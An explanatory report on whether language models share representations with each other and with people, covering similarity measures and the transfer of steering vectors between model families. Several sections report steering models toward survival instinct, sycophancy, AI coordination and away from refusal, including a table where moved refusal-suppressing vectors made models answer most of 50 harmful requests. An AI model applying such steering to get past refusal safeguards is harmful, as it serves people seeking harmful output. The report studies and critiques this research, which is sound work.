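# Do Large Language Models Share Their Representations with One Another and with People?

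## What is being compared, and how similarity is measured

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It represents each word as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. One claim about these vectors is that language models trained separately, at different sizes and often by different organisations, arrange words and texts in much the same relations to one another. A second claim, called carry-over in this report, builds on the first. If a researcher has found that one model's arrangement resembles the one people report, the resemblance may also hold in other models that nobody has checked.

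Both are claims about representational alignment, the degree to which two systems place the same items in the same relations to one another. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys the idea's history in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, where it has had half a dozen names. The systems can be two networks, two people, or a network and a group of people. Even when one side is human, the comparison must use the same items for both, as the definition in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) requires. Whether carry-over is a safe inference depends a good deal on which of several meanings of "resembles" is used, because two models can be nearly identical under one and very different under another.

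### Embeddings, hidden states and unembeddings

A language model first splits its text into tokens. Common words are usually one token each, and rarer words are made up of several. For each token in its vocabulary, the model stores a vector of *d* numbers, called the token embedding. This vector is the same wherever the token occurs, so "bank" has the same token embedding whether the text is about rivers or loans.

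The layers of the network then work the context in. In the notation of Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, the token embedding is the starting hidden state $h^0$, and each layer adds something to it:

$$h^{i+1} = h^i + F^i(h^i)$$

Here $F^i$ is the computation of layer *i*, which also uses the other tokens in the context. After a few layers, the hidden state for "bank" in "the river bank" is no longer the same as for "bank" in "the bank refused the loan".

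To predict the next token, the model takes the inner product of its final hidden state with one vector per token, called the token's unembedding. The larger the product, the more probable the model makes that token. Some models use the same table of vectors for embeddings and unembeddings ("tied" weights), while others learn two separate tables.

A simple way to represent a whole sentence or document as one vector, called a sentence embedding, is to average the hidden states over all its tokens. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) did this for the language models they compared in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Researchers can also use dedicated text encoders, which are networks trained to give nearby vectors to texts with similar meanings.

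A result about token embeddings may not hold for hidden states, or vice versa. A token's embedding does not depend on context, while its hidden state depends on the layer and the surrounding words. A study that uses hidden states therefore has to specify which layer and which sentences it used.

### Why researchers compare relations and not coordinates

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, and GPT-2 XL, the largest version, uses 1,600. Vectors of different lengths cannot be subtracted from each other. Even if the lengths matched, subtraction would not help much, because the axes are largely arbitrary.

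Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, explain why two networks' activations can't simply be compared coordinate by coordinate. A layer passes on a table of activations *X*, with one row per item, and the next layer multiplies it by its weights *W*. If we replace *X* by *XA*, for any invertible matrix *A*, and *W* by $A^{-1}W$, the product is the same, because $XAA^{-1}W = XW$. The replacement can therefore change the coordinates without changing the network's output. Rotations are a special case. Training usually begins from random weights that favour no orientation, so there is no strong reason to expect two runs on identical data to settle on the same axes.

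A rotation preserves the relations among items. If *Q* is a rotation, then $(Qx)\cdot(Qy) = x\cdot y$ for any two vectors *x* and *y*, and the distance between them stays the same too. Kornblith and colleagues therefore adopted a method from neuroscience. They measured how similar every pair of items is inside each model, then compared the two tables of similarities. With *n* items, both tables are *n* by *n*, even if the two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

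### Four measures

Item *i* has the vector $x_i$ in model A and $y_i$ in model B. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors in one model is the cosine of the angle between them, $x_i\cdot x_j / (\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|)$, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** fills one similarity matrix per model, $S^A$ and $S^B$, and correlates their entries over all pairs of different items:

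$$\mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}\big(S^A_{ij},\, S^B_{ij}\big), \qquad i<j$$

Neuroscientists developed the method to compare systems whose parts do not correspond. In an early application, described in a survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues, Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed the same pictures of objects to macaques with electrodes in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway, and to people in an fMRI scanner. The electrodes do not match up one to one with the small blocks of tissue that a scanner records. But the researchers could use each species' responses to make a table of how much the responses to any two pictures differed, and the two tables were similar. Lee and colleagues apply the same idea to 20,000 tokens at a time, which makes about 200 million pairs per model.

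With Pearson correlation, adding a constant to all of a model's similarities or multiplying them all by a positive constant does not change the RSA score. One model's cosines could all lie between 0.8 and 0.9 while another's range from 0 to 1, and the score could still be perfect. With a rank correlation such as Spearman's, the score also stays the same under any other change that keeps the pairs in the same order of similarity.

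**Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA)** starts from the tables *X* and *Y* themselves, after subtracting the mean of each column:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\;\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_F$ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Kornblith and colleagues show that the formula's numerator, though written in terms of features, equals the sum, over all pairs of items, of the pair's inner product in A times its inner product in B. CKA is therefore the cosine between two centred tables of inner products, and it runs from 0 to 1. It is unaffected by rotation and uniform rescaling but sensitive to uneven stretching. Kornblith and colleagues consider this sensitivity an advantage because networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components (the directions along which the items vary most), so the relative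 size of directions carries information.

Directions with little variance barely affect the CKA score, even though a system may depend on a weak signal as heavily as on a strong one. Muttenthaler and colleagues raise this objection against similarity measures generally. It matters a lot for carry-over, because two models could reach a high CKA over thousands of words and still represent a single attribute differently, if that attribute accounts for a small part of the variation among the words. "CKA" also names a small family of estimators, some of them biased in small samples, and the choice among them can shift the result considerably, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

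**Neighbour overlap** discards most of the table. For each item *i* it takes the set $N_k(i)$ of the *k* nearest other items in each model and counts how many the two sets have in common, averaged over all *n* items:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)\big|$$

An early comparison of this kind, *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (2023), took 45,000 tokens shared by three families of multilingual models and compared the 100 nearest neighbours of each token. Models in the XLM-R family shared up to 60 of the 100 with one another, while the smaller of two BLOOM models shared only 5 to 10 with models from other families. Even an overlap of 5 is about twenty times what chance would give, since Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected overlap between unrelated spaces is a fraction $k/(n-1)$ of the neighbours, or about 0.2 of the 100 here. Raw scores need a baseline like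 this, and calibration provides one by recomputing the score after shuffling which items in the two models are paired.

The overlap ignores the order of the neighbours within the set and everything outside it. Its meaning also depends on the size of the collection. A text's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a collection of 100,000 texts than in one of 1,000, so two models must match in finer detail to agree on them.

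In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank such criteria by strength. If two models agree on all distances up to a common factor, they also agree on which of any two distances is larger. This implies that they agree on how each item ranks all the others by nearness, which in turn implies that they agree on every set of nearest neighbours. The reverse implications do not hold. For instance, taking the square root of every distance in one model leaves all neighbour sets unchanged but can lower CKA. So a finding of shared neighbours does not support a claim about shared distances.

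**A linear map** is the fourth option, and it works on the coordinates after all. One looks for the matrix *M* that best turns the vectors of A into the vectors of B, and reports the share of B's variation that it reproduces (with *Y* centred as before):

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_M \|Y - XM\|_F^2}{\|Y\|_F^2}$$

*M* can be rectangular, so the two models may have different dimensions. A may predict B well while B predicts A badly, for example because A contains everything in B and more. Any invertible stretching of A leaves unchanged how well a linear map can predict B from it. The survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues gives the example of two systems, one with 99% of its neurons devoted to signal P and 1% to signal Q, and the other with the proportions reversed. Regression scores them as identical, because either signal can be read from either system. RSA scores them as very dissimilar, because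 items that are far apart in one are close together in the other. Both results are valid, since regression measures what information is present and RSA measures how much of the space it takes up.

A fitted map's flexibility can make unrelated models look similar. When a model has at least as many dimensions as there are items, and its vectors are linearly independent, some *M* will reproduce the other model's vectors exactly, even if they are random numbers. The map's accuracy is therefore evidence of similarity only when it is measured on items that the researcher left out of the fitting.

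With that precaution, a map can also be informative about how closely a model resembles people. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) used one set of human responses to learn a linear map for image classifiers that are now well out of date. The map brought the networks substantially closer to human similarity judgments in two other datasets. The networks seem to have already contained much of the human structure, but with the wrong weights on its dimensions. Anyone who says that a model "represents objects as people do" should therefore say whether this is true of the original vectors or only after such a correction.

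RSA, CKA and neighbour overlap ignore, by design, whether the two spaces coincide. This seems harmless when comparing separate models, but it matters within a single model. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) gave models two versions of English with separate tokens, as though they were two languages. In a model of 360 million parameters, the two sets of token embeddings had strongly similar geometry by CKA and neighbour overlap, about as similar as the embeddings of two separately trained models, but this was not enough for knowledge to pass well from one version to the other. Transfer jumped under interventions such as mixing the two versions within a text. The direct cosine between corresponding tokens also rose sharply, while the relational scores rose only from an already high level.

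### Four words in two models

The measures can give different results. For example, here are the similarities that two imaginary models assign to the six pairs among *dog*, *cat*, *car* and *truck*.

| Pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| dog–car | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| dog–truck | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| cat–car | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| cat–truck | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| car–truck | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Only dog–truck has the same value in both models, but the Pearson correlation between the columns is 0.97. In both models, dog and cat are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are car and truck. The overlap is therefore complete, but chance alone would give an overlap of one third with four items. If the numbers are cosines between vectors of length 1, linear CKA is 0.99. A linear map between the models would fit perfectly, but this would not be evidence of similarity, because four items are too few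 to constrain the map in any space of realistic size.

Most of that 0.97 comes from the two high values. Without dog–cat and car–truck, only the four pairs of an animal with a vehicle remain, and the correlation drops to 0.43. Spearman's correlation over all six pairs is 0.87. The neighbours also begin to differ at *k* = 2, since the second-nearest word to *cat* is *truck* in model A and *car* in model B. The two models clearly agree in grouping animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles, but the 0.97 does not show that they agree about finer relations. A high correlation over 20,000 words can mislead in the same way if the words fall into a few obvious groups, so the result depends partly on which items are chosen.

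### Where the human side of the comparison comes from

Researchers can read a network's vectors directly, but they have to infer the structure of people's representations from behaviour or measurements of the brain.

The simplest method is to ask people to rate each word on a scale, such as kind to cruel, and average their answers. This gives one number per word on each scale, which researchers can compare with the word's position along some direction in a model. However, the ratings cover only the scales that researchers thought of.

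Similarity judgments avoid that restriction. People judge how alike two items are, and a technique called multidimensional scaling places the items in a low-dimensional space so that similar ones lie close together. But large collections have too many pairs to judge easily. THINGS, a widely used collection of 1,854 object concepts, has more than 1.7 million pairs.

In a triplet task, a person sees three items and picks the odd one out, or says which of two is more like the third, so nobody has to interpret a rating such as "4 out of 7". *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) takes its human data from the largest effort of this type, in which 12,340 people made 4.7 million odd-one-out choices over the THINGS objects. Those choices cover less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets,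 so an algorithm fits a vector to each object to account for the choices people made and estimate the rest. The human "representation" in such studies is this fitted set of vectors, and it depends on the assumptions of the fitting, including that each object should score on only a few dimensions. A language model can take the same kind of test by answering questions in words. The model's pattern of answers is then compared with people's, which may not reveal anything about the vectors inside the model.

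Brain recordings are the remaining source. A scanner or electrodes on the scalp record a person's responses to words or pictures, and the researcher compares the response patterns with a network's hidden states using RSA or, very often, a linear map. This comes closer to comparing like with like, because both are internal states, but it is also noisier. Scanner and scalp signals are indirect, and Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that they can distort or enhance features relative to what the brain itself has available.

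None of these sources is perfectly repeatable, and that puts a limit on every score. Suppose a researcher splits the participants at random into two halves, builds a similarity matrix from each half, and finds that the two matrices correlate at 0.68. A standard correction for having used only half of the people each time, $2r/(1+r)$, gives the full data a reliability of about 0.81. Textbook measurement theory then relates the correlation one observes to the one that noise-free data would show:

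$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{rel}_{\text{human}}\times \mathrm{rel}_{\text{model}}}$$

If a model always gives the same answer ($\mathrm{rel}_{\text{model}} = 1$) and human reliability is 0.81, the highest correlation to expect is $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$, even if the model matches the human structure exactly. A score of 0.6 is very good when the ceiling is 0.65 but only moderate when it is 0.95. Triplet tasks have a ceiling for the same reason. If seven in ten people choose the same item on a typical triplet, no fixed set of answers can match individual choices more than about 70% of the time.

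Part of the scatter also reflects real differences in how people organise animals or social groups. Speakers of different languages differ too. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a comparison of 1,010 word meanings across 41 languages, in which number and kinship terms aligned best, and words for natural kinds and common actions much less well. In most of this literature, "human-like" means close to the average of the particular people who took the test, and a model may match that average better than many of those people do.

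### Likeness of concepts and agreement in values

In AI safety, "alignment" usually means value alignment, or getting a system to act in keeping with human values. Representational alignment does not imply it. A model can place *cruel* next to *vicious* and far from *gentle*, rank a list of acts from kind to cruel just as people would, and still act cruelly when somebody asks it to or when its training has rewarded that. Some grasp of the concept is arguably needed to avoid cruelty reliably, but it is equally useful to someone who wants to be cruel, such as a torturer.

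Two networks can also give the same outputs from different internal arrangements. The survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues compares this to quicksort and bubblesort, which are very different procedures that return the same sorted list. It concludes that representational alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for aligned outputs. The survey still sees a practical link, because what a system represents constrains what it can easily learn to do, so a mismatch in representation may help to explain a mismatch in behaviour. It also mentions work that finds a direction inside a model related to honesty and makes honest answers more likely by shifting the model's hidden states along it. Somebody still has to choose which way to shift them, since even a human-like similarity matrix does not determine this.

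## Token embeddings within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families

Token embeddings are a convenient place to look for shared structure because comparing them doesn't require choosing a layer or a set of sentences. Two models with the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, each have one vector for every token in the same vocabulary. Lee and colleagues used this match to compare models of different sizes within three families: four sizes of GPT-2, five of Meta's Llama 3 (1, 3, 8, 11 and 70 billion parameters; the 11B model also accepts images) and three of Google's Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion).

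### Which tables of vectors agree

For each family, Lee and colleagues ran RSA on 20,000 randomly drawn tokens, using cosine to measure the similarity between tokens and Pearson correlation to compare the models' similarity matrices. Most pairs of models within GPT-2 and within Llama 3 correlated highly. A base Llama 3 model and its instruction-tuned version, which Meta had trained further to follow requests, correlated at nearly 1, so this training hardly moves the tokens relative to one another. The Gemma 2 models correlated poorly with one another, and Lee and colleagues don't know why.

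In Llama 3, the 8B, 11B and 70B models have untied weights, meaning that their embeddings and unembeddings are separate tables. Their unembeddings correlate highly with those of the other Llama 3 models, but their embeddings do not.

Lee and colleagues leave the cause open. Training may constrain embeddings less than unembeddings. The model scores the whole vocabulary at every prediction, so each training step adjusts all the unembeddings at least slightly, including those of tokens that should score low. A token's embedding changes only when the token appears in the text, and the first layers can rearrange whatever they receive. Embeddings would therefore be freer to differ from one training run to the next. A tied model uses one table for both, so the constraints on unembeddings also apply to its embeddings. But this does not explain why embeddings still differ between Gemma 2 models, whose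 weights are tied.

The vocabularies also contain word fragments, numbers, computer code and pieces of other languages, so a random sample of tokens is not a random sample of concepts. Part of a high correlation could come from the separation between these broad groups, as with the animals and vehicles in the four-word example. Showing that the models also represent, say, personality words similarly would require a separate test.

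### Agreement close to a token

Two further tests look only at a token's surroundings. One uses locally linear embedding, a method that rebuilds each token's vector as a weighted mixture of its ten nearest neighbours:

$$\min_{w}\Big\|e_i-\sum_{j\in N_{10}(i)}w_{ij}\,e_j\Big\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j w_{ij}=1$$

The mixture for *police* might combine different amounts of *cops*, *Officers* and *NYPD*. Rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling the space leaves the weights unchanged, so Lee and colleagues could compare a token's weights in two models directly, by taking their cosine. For most tokens in the Llama 3 unembeddings, the cosine was high. They report the same trend for GPT-2, for the Llama 3 embeddings and even for Gemma 2. This is compatible with the low correlations above, because near neighbours can match even when the full table of distances does not.

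The score probably depends more on which neighbours the models share than on how they weight them. If all ten weights were equal and two models had *m* neighbours in common, the cosine would be *m*/10. Some tokens score zero. Lee and colleagues suspect that these are tokens such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", which are in the tokenizer's vocabulary but rarely appear in the training text, so their vectors are still close to their random starting values.

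The other local test estimates how many dimensions the region around a token occupies. Lee and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted the components needed to cover 95% of the variance. In GPT-2 medium, the count is 508 for "56", 577 for "police", 599 for "Nissan" and 635 for the fragment "oit". Random vectors need about 605, give or take 7. Tokens with closely related neighbours, such as "56", which is surrounded by other numbers, tend to have lower counts than tokens such as "oit", whose neighbours have nothing obvious in common. But "Nissan" is surrounded by other car makers, and its count is within the random range. The evidence that tokens lie on a low-dimensional surface is therefore weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

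The counts for 500 tokens correlate highly between models in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but poorly between Gemma 2 models. Gemma 2 therefore passes the test with ten neighbours but fails the one with 1,200. The similarity between its models seems to hold only among each token's nearest neighbours.

### How separate are these models?

The small Llama 3 models were made from a larger one, so for them the Llama 3 result is not evidence that separate training runs arrive at the same arrangement. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it said it had made the 1B and 3B models by pruning the 8B model of Llama 3.1, which means removing parts of the trained network. It had then trained them with the output scores of the 8B and 70B models as extra targets, a technique called distillation.

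Pruning can pass a large model's embedding geometry directly to a smaller one. The 8B model has 4,096 numbers per token and the 1B model has 2,048. If half of the numbers in every vector were deleted, the cosines between the shortened vectors would usually still follow the original ones quite closely, before any further training. Distillation also encourages similar geometry, because a small model can more easily reproduce a large model's scores for every token if its unembeddings are related to one another in similar ways. The likeness among the 1B, 3B and 8B models is at least partly inherited, so it is weak evidence of what two organisations would get if they started from different random weights.

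Other comparisons are less affected by this problem. The unembeddings of the 8B and 70B models agree, though their embeddings do not. None of the four GPT-2 models is known to have been pruned, but they come from one developer and share a tokenizer. They probably share most of their training text too, although Lee and colleagues say they can only assume this for the families they studied.

A comparison across developers is therefore stronger evidence. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compared 23 base language models from five families: Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3. It used 1,456 ordinary English words that are single tokens in all five tokenizers. Between families, the unembeddings reached a CKA of 0.64, on a version of the measure that averages zero for unrelated models. So a good part of the agreement between unembeddings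 does not require a common ancestor or tokenizer. But the five developers' training texts surely overlap, since all of them draw heavily on the public web.

Shared descent still affects concept directions, the directions in a model's vector space along which some attribute varies. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared two variants of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, one tuned to follow instructions and one tuned to reason at length. For ten traits, it measured how much a trait's direction improved the prediction of text that a model had produced under that trait. On ordinary text, pairing the instruction-tuned variant with itself cut the prediction loss by 61.3%, and a pairing across the two variants cut it by 57.3%. Every pairing of these variants gave a positive result, but not every pairing between families did.

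### Moving a steering vector

A steering vector is a vector added to a model's hidden states to make a behaviour more or less likely. Researchers usually obtain one by averaging the hidden states at some layer over texts that show the behaviour, doing the same for matched texts that don't, and subtracting the second average from the first. The result has the same dimension as that model's hidden states and has no meaning in another model's coordinates. Lee and colleagues' method, EMB2EMB, transfers steering vectors between models in four steps.

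1. Draw 100,000 tokens and look up each one's unembedding in the source model, $u_t$, and in the target model, $u'_t$. (GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens, so this number must refer to Llama 3.)
2. Find the matrix that best turns the source vectors into the target vectors by least squares:
$$M=\arg\min_{M}\sum_t\|M u_t-u'_t\|^2$$
3. Take a steering vector *v* from some layer of the source model and compute *Mv*, which has the right length for the target.
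4. While the target model is running, add *Mv*, multiplied by a strength α, to its hidden state at a chosen layer:
$$h^{i+1}=h^i+F^i(h^i)+\alpha M v$$

The map is fitted only to the vocabulary, not to hidden states or examples of the behaviour. It is also fitted to far more tokens than a vector has dimensions, so unlike the overflexible maps in the previous section, it can't reproduce arbitrary vectors exactly.

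Why should a map between output tables move a behaviour? A token's score is the inner product of its unembedding with the final hidden state, so adding α*v* at the last layer changes the score of token *t* by $\alpha\, v\cdot u_t$, if one ignores the rescaling that models apply just before the output. In the target, the moved vector changes the score by

$$\alpha\,(Mv)\cdot u'_t\;\approx\;\alpha\,(Mv)\cdot(Mu_t)=\alpha\, v^{\top}M^{\top}M\,u_t$$

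If *M* is a rotation multiplied by a constant, then $M^{\top}M$ is a multiple of the identity, and the moved vector raises and lowers the same tokens in the same proportions as the original. If two models' unembeddings share the same geometry, a near-rotation can map one table onto the other. A map that stretches the space unevenly could fit the tokens well and still distort the effect of *v*.

Most steering happens in the middle layers, where the argument is less strict. Lee and colleagues point out that each layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so an early shift can persist to the final layer. But later layers also react to the shift, and the middle layers may not use the same directions as the output, so experiments are needed to test whether the directions match well enough.

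For Llama 3, Lee and colleagues used steering vectors for seven behaviours: coordinating with other AIs, corrigibility (willingness to be corrected), hallucination, myopic reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Each test question has two possible answers. For example, one question about myopic reward offers a million dollars today or a billion in a year, and the score is the probability the model gives to the short-sighted answer. They moved vectors from the 1B and 3B models into the 8B model, and from the 1B and 8B models into the 3B model. In most cases, the probability changed with steering strength in much the same way as it did with the target model's own vector.

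For GPT-2, the researchers subtracted toxicity vectors while the models continued 1,199 prompts known to bring out toxic text. An automated service rated the results. Vectors from a GPT-2 model of another size usually reduced toxicity about as much as a model's own vectors.

The tokens closest to a moved vector give some idea of what it encodes, and the behaviour seems to survive the move with some noise. When Lee and colleagues moved the myopia vector from layer 14 of the 8B model into the 3B model, the vector's nearest unembeddings included *straightforward*, *simpler* and *immediate*. The reversed vector from layer 26 was close to *Wait* and *waiting*, but also to *two* and *three*. The neighbours of a moved toxicity vector in GPT-2 medium included two swear words, *Redditor*, *DEM* and a string of semicolons.

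These results have two limits. The transferred vectors are compared with no steering and with the target's own vector, but not with a random vector of the same length, which would have been useful. Also, all of the Llama 3 transfers are among the 1B, 3B and 8B models, the ones that share an ancestor, so the GPT-2 experiment is better evidence that a common ancestor isn't required.

Slightly earlier, in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2023) also used output vectors to transfer control between models. They steered a model by changing its unembeddings instead of its hidden states, replacing each vector *e* with $(I+\epsilon W)e$, where *W* is a learned matrix and ε sets the strength. To move *W* to another model, they fitted a linear map *H* from the target's unembeddings to the source's and used $H^{\top}WH$.

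A matrix learned on GPT-2 large reduced toxicity in the other GPT-2 sizes and in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from another developer. Han and colleagues took the toxicity score of the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt and averaged these scores over prompts. Unmodified GPT-2 small scored 0.527. A matrix trained for that model lowered the score to 0.296, and the matrix from GPT-2 large lowered it to 0.307. In GPT-2 medium, the matrix from GPT-2 large did clearly worse than the one trained for that model, scoring 0.308 against 0.215.

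### When the embeddings do not match

Transfer also works in Gemma 2, where it should fail if it depended on matching unembeddings. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, achieved it with a different kind of map. They ran the 2B and 9B models on the same text, using 10 million tokens for the base models, and fitted an affine map (a matrix plus a constant offset) from hidden states in one model to hidden states at a similar relative depth in the other. They hypothesize that such a map exists whenever two models share a tokenizer and training data.

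A vector that suppresses refusals worked about as well when moved from one model to the other, in either direction, as the receiving model's own vector. On most of the multiple-choice behaviours tested, the 9B model's answers under a moved vector correlated highly with its answers under its own vector. So the two Gemma 2 models' hidden states are related, even though the correlations between their token embeddings are low.

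One of the paper's supporting arguments is unsound. Bello and colleagues took a dictionary of 16,384 learned features for each model and mapped the 9B model's dictionary linearly onto the 2B model's. This left an error of about 114, which they contrast with a much larger error for random matrices. But each feature vector in the 9B dictionary has 3,584 numbers, and that many unrelated predictors will explain 3,584/16,384 of the variation by chance. If every feature vector has length 1, as is usual in such dictionaries, two unrelated dictionaries would leave an error of $\sqrt{16{,}384-3{,}584}\approx 113$. The random matrices presumably did worse only because their entries were larger. The steering results do not depend on this argument, but they come from a single family. Bello and colleagues also mention concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues that found mixed or negative results for affine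 maps.

### Between families

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) moved steering vectors for eleven concepts among Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have three different tokenizers. The moved vectors performed almost exactly like the receiving model's own. On the survival-instinct questions, for example, Llama 2's own vector raised the probability of the target answer from 33.9% to 60.0%, while vectors from Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 raised it to 59.95% and 59.97%.

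This result is too good because, in the main experiment, Huang and colleagues fitted the map to the same texts that define the steering vector. There were at most 1,000 pairs of texts per concept, while the hidden states have 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions. With fewer texts than dimensions, least squares can normally send every source vector exactly to its partner in the target model. For most concepts, the steering vector is an average of differences between these same vectors, so the map must send it to the target's own steering vector, even if the two models have nothing in common.

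A second experiment is fairer because it fits the map to texts about a different concept. The table shows what share of 50 harmful requests got harmful answers with each kind of map.

| Source → target | No steering | Map from the same concept's texts | Map from another concept's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Llama 2 | 0% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 → Llama 2 | 0% | 96% | 36% |
| Llama 2 → Qwen2 | 0% | 90% | 42% |
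| Llama 3.1 → Qwen2 | 0% | 88% | 32% |
| Llama 2 → Llama 3.1 | 4% | 96% | 38% |
| Qwen2 → Llama 3.1 | 4% | 98% | 64% |

Steering does transfer between the families to some extent, since 32% is well above zero. But in five of the six cases the effect is much smaller than the main experiment suggests. Huang and colleagues set the steering strength by hand for each case, which makes some of the rows hard to compare. The strength was the same in both experiments for the two transfers into Llama 3.1 and the transfer from Llama 3.1 to Llama 2, and the effect drops by a large amount in all three.

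For fear, the average rating of the answers on a scale from 0 to 10 was between 7.2 and 9.2 with the first kind of map and between 3.4 and 7.1 with the second. The two transfers into Llama 2 scored slightly lower than the model did without steering. For the transfers into Qwen2, Huang and colleagues used a steering strength of 6.0 in the first experiment and only 0.5 in the second, so weaker steering may explain some of the drop.

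They count 4 failures in 216 cases for the main experiment and 17 in 216 for the other. Their published results include 108 comparisons with an unsteered model in each experiment. By a direct count, the moved vector did worse than no steering in 10 of these comparisons in the main experiment and 22 in the other. The second test is arguably too strict, just as the first is too lenient. A few hundred texts about one concept are very little data for fitting a map with thousands of dimensions on each side, and a map fitted to broader text might well have done better.

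Murphy and Brostow used a much larger set of words and tested on words that the map had not seen. Their method also deals with the loose part of the argument for EMB2EMB, the step from the output to the middle layers. They measured how a small change in the hidden state at layer ℓ changes the final hidden state, averaged over many contexts. This gives a matrix $J_\ell$, and the direction at layer ℓ that most promotes token *t* is then

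$$v_t=J_\ell^{\top}u_t$$

If the layers in between left the hidden state unchanged, $J_\ell$ would be the identity and $v_t$ would be the unembedding itself, as EMB2EMB in effect assumes. Using the $v_t$ directions instead of the raw unembeddings raised the CKA between families from 0.64 to 0.78 in the late layers. The CKA was only 0.50 at the first layer, and it was 0.002 with shuffled words.

Murphy and Brostow then fitted a map on 6,000 words and used it to steer with 300 others that shared no word stems with the first set. A pure rotation kept 92% of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear map. The models' directions for words therefore differ mostly by orientation, with little uneven stretching, which is the condition the EMB2EMB argument needs for inner products to carry over. However, the 92% is measured against vectors moved by the unrestricted map, not the target model's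 own vectors. The test also used directions that make a model more likely to write a particular word, such as *elephant*, and these are simpler than directions for sycophancy or fear.

Several other experiments have moved concepts or facts between separately trained models:

- *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted a rotation between monolingual models, one English and the others French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese. The rotation carried facts across, although it had been fitted for a different task. Inserting the unrotated vectors sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect.
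- *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) moved emotion directions from Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL, two models that process images as well as text. Generic photographs, without any from emotion datasets, were enough to fit the rotation.
- *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) translated a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen through a dictionary of features learned from both models at once. Steering then produced similar behaviour in the two.

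None of the three shows that transfer between families is as reliable as transfer within a family. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), a refusal-related vector from Llama-3.2-1B again transferred better within its own family. The best method for each target succeeded 86% and 80% of the time on two larger Llama models but only 49% and 40% on two Qwen2.5 models.

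### Reading a concept and changing it

These steering experiments all change a model's behaviour, whereas studying carry-over mostly involves reading a model's representations. If one model's vectors place *cruel* and *gentle* at opposite ends of a line, as people do, testing whether another model has a matching line doesn't require steering it. A direction used for reading is called a probe, and its score for a text is its inner product with the text's hidden state.

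*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares probing with steering in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps between models on neutral text, without labels for either concept, which ruled out the near-automatic success in Huang and colleagues' main experiment.

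Reading and steering need different maps. A steering vector is a displacement, so it moves forward through the map from model A to model B. A probe *w* works on A's hidden states, and to use it in B one first has to translate B's states back into A's coordinates. This amounts to multiplying the probe by the transpose of the reverse map:

$$\delta_B=M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A,\qquad w_B=M_{B\to A}^{\top}\,w_A$$

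The rules for moving probes and steering vectors between models give the same vector under a pure rotation, but not under general linear maps. In that case, a study that moves a probe by the steering rule may underestimate how much the models share.

The moved probes kept between 81% and 91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probes. For example, if a native probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one 90% of the time, where chance is 50%, a moved probe that keeps 85% of that 40-point advantage does so 84% of the time. The moved steering vectors kept less of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 cases (six ordered pairs of models, two concepts), though the size of the gap is uncertain. Sadeghi and Becker set thresholds in advance for strong and weak sharing, and nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive.

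Even within one model, the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best for steering toward it. A good probe can use anything correlated with the concept, including features that don't influence the model's behaviour. A failed steering transfer is therefore weak evidence that the second model lacks the concept. This applies both to probes for whether a model's answer is correct and to directions fitted to human ratings, such as kind to cruel. But truthfulness and sentiment are broad distinctions with plenty of labelled text. A probe that separates good reviews from bad ones in two models may not order the reviews in between as people would.

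## Text encoders and learned features from unrelated models

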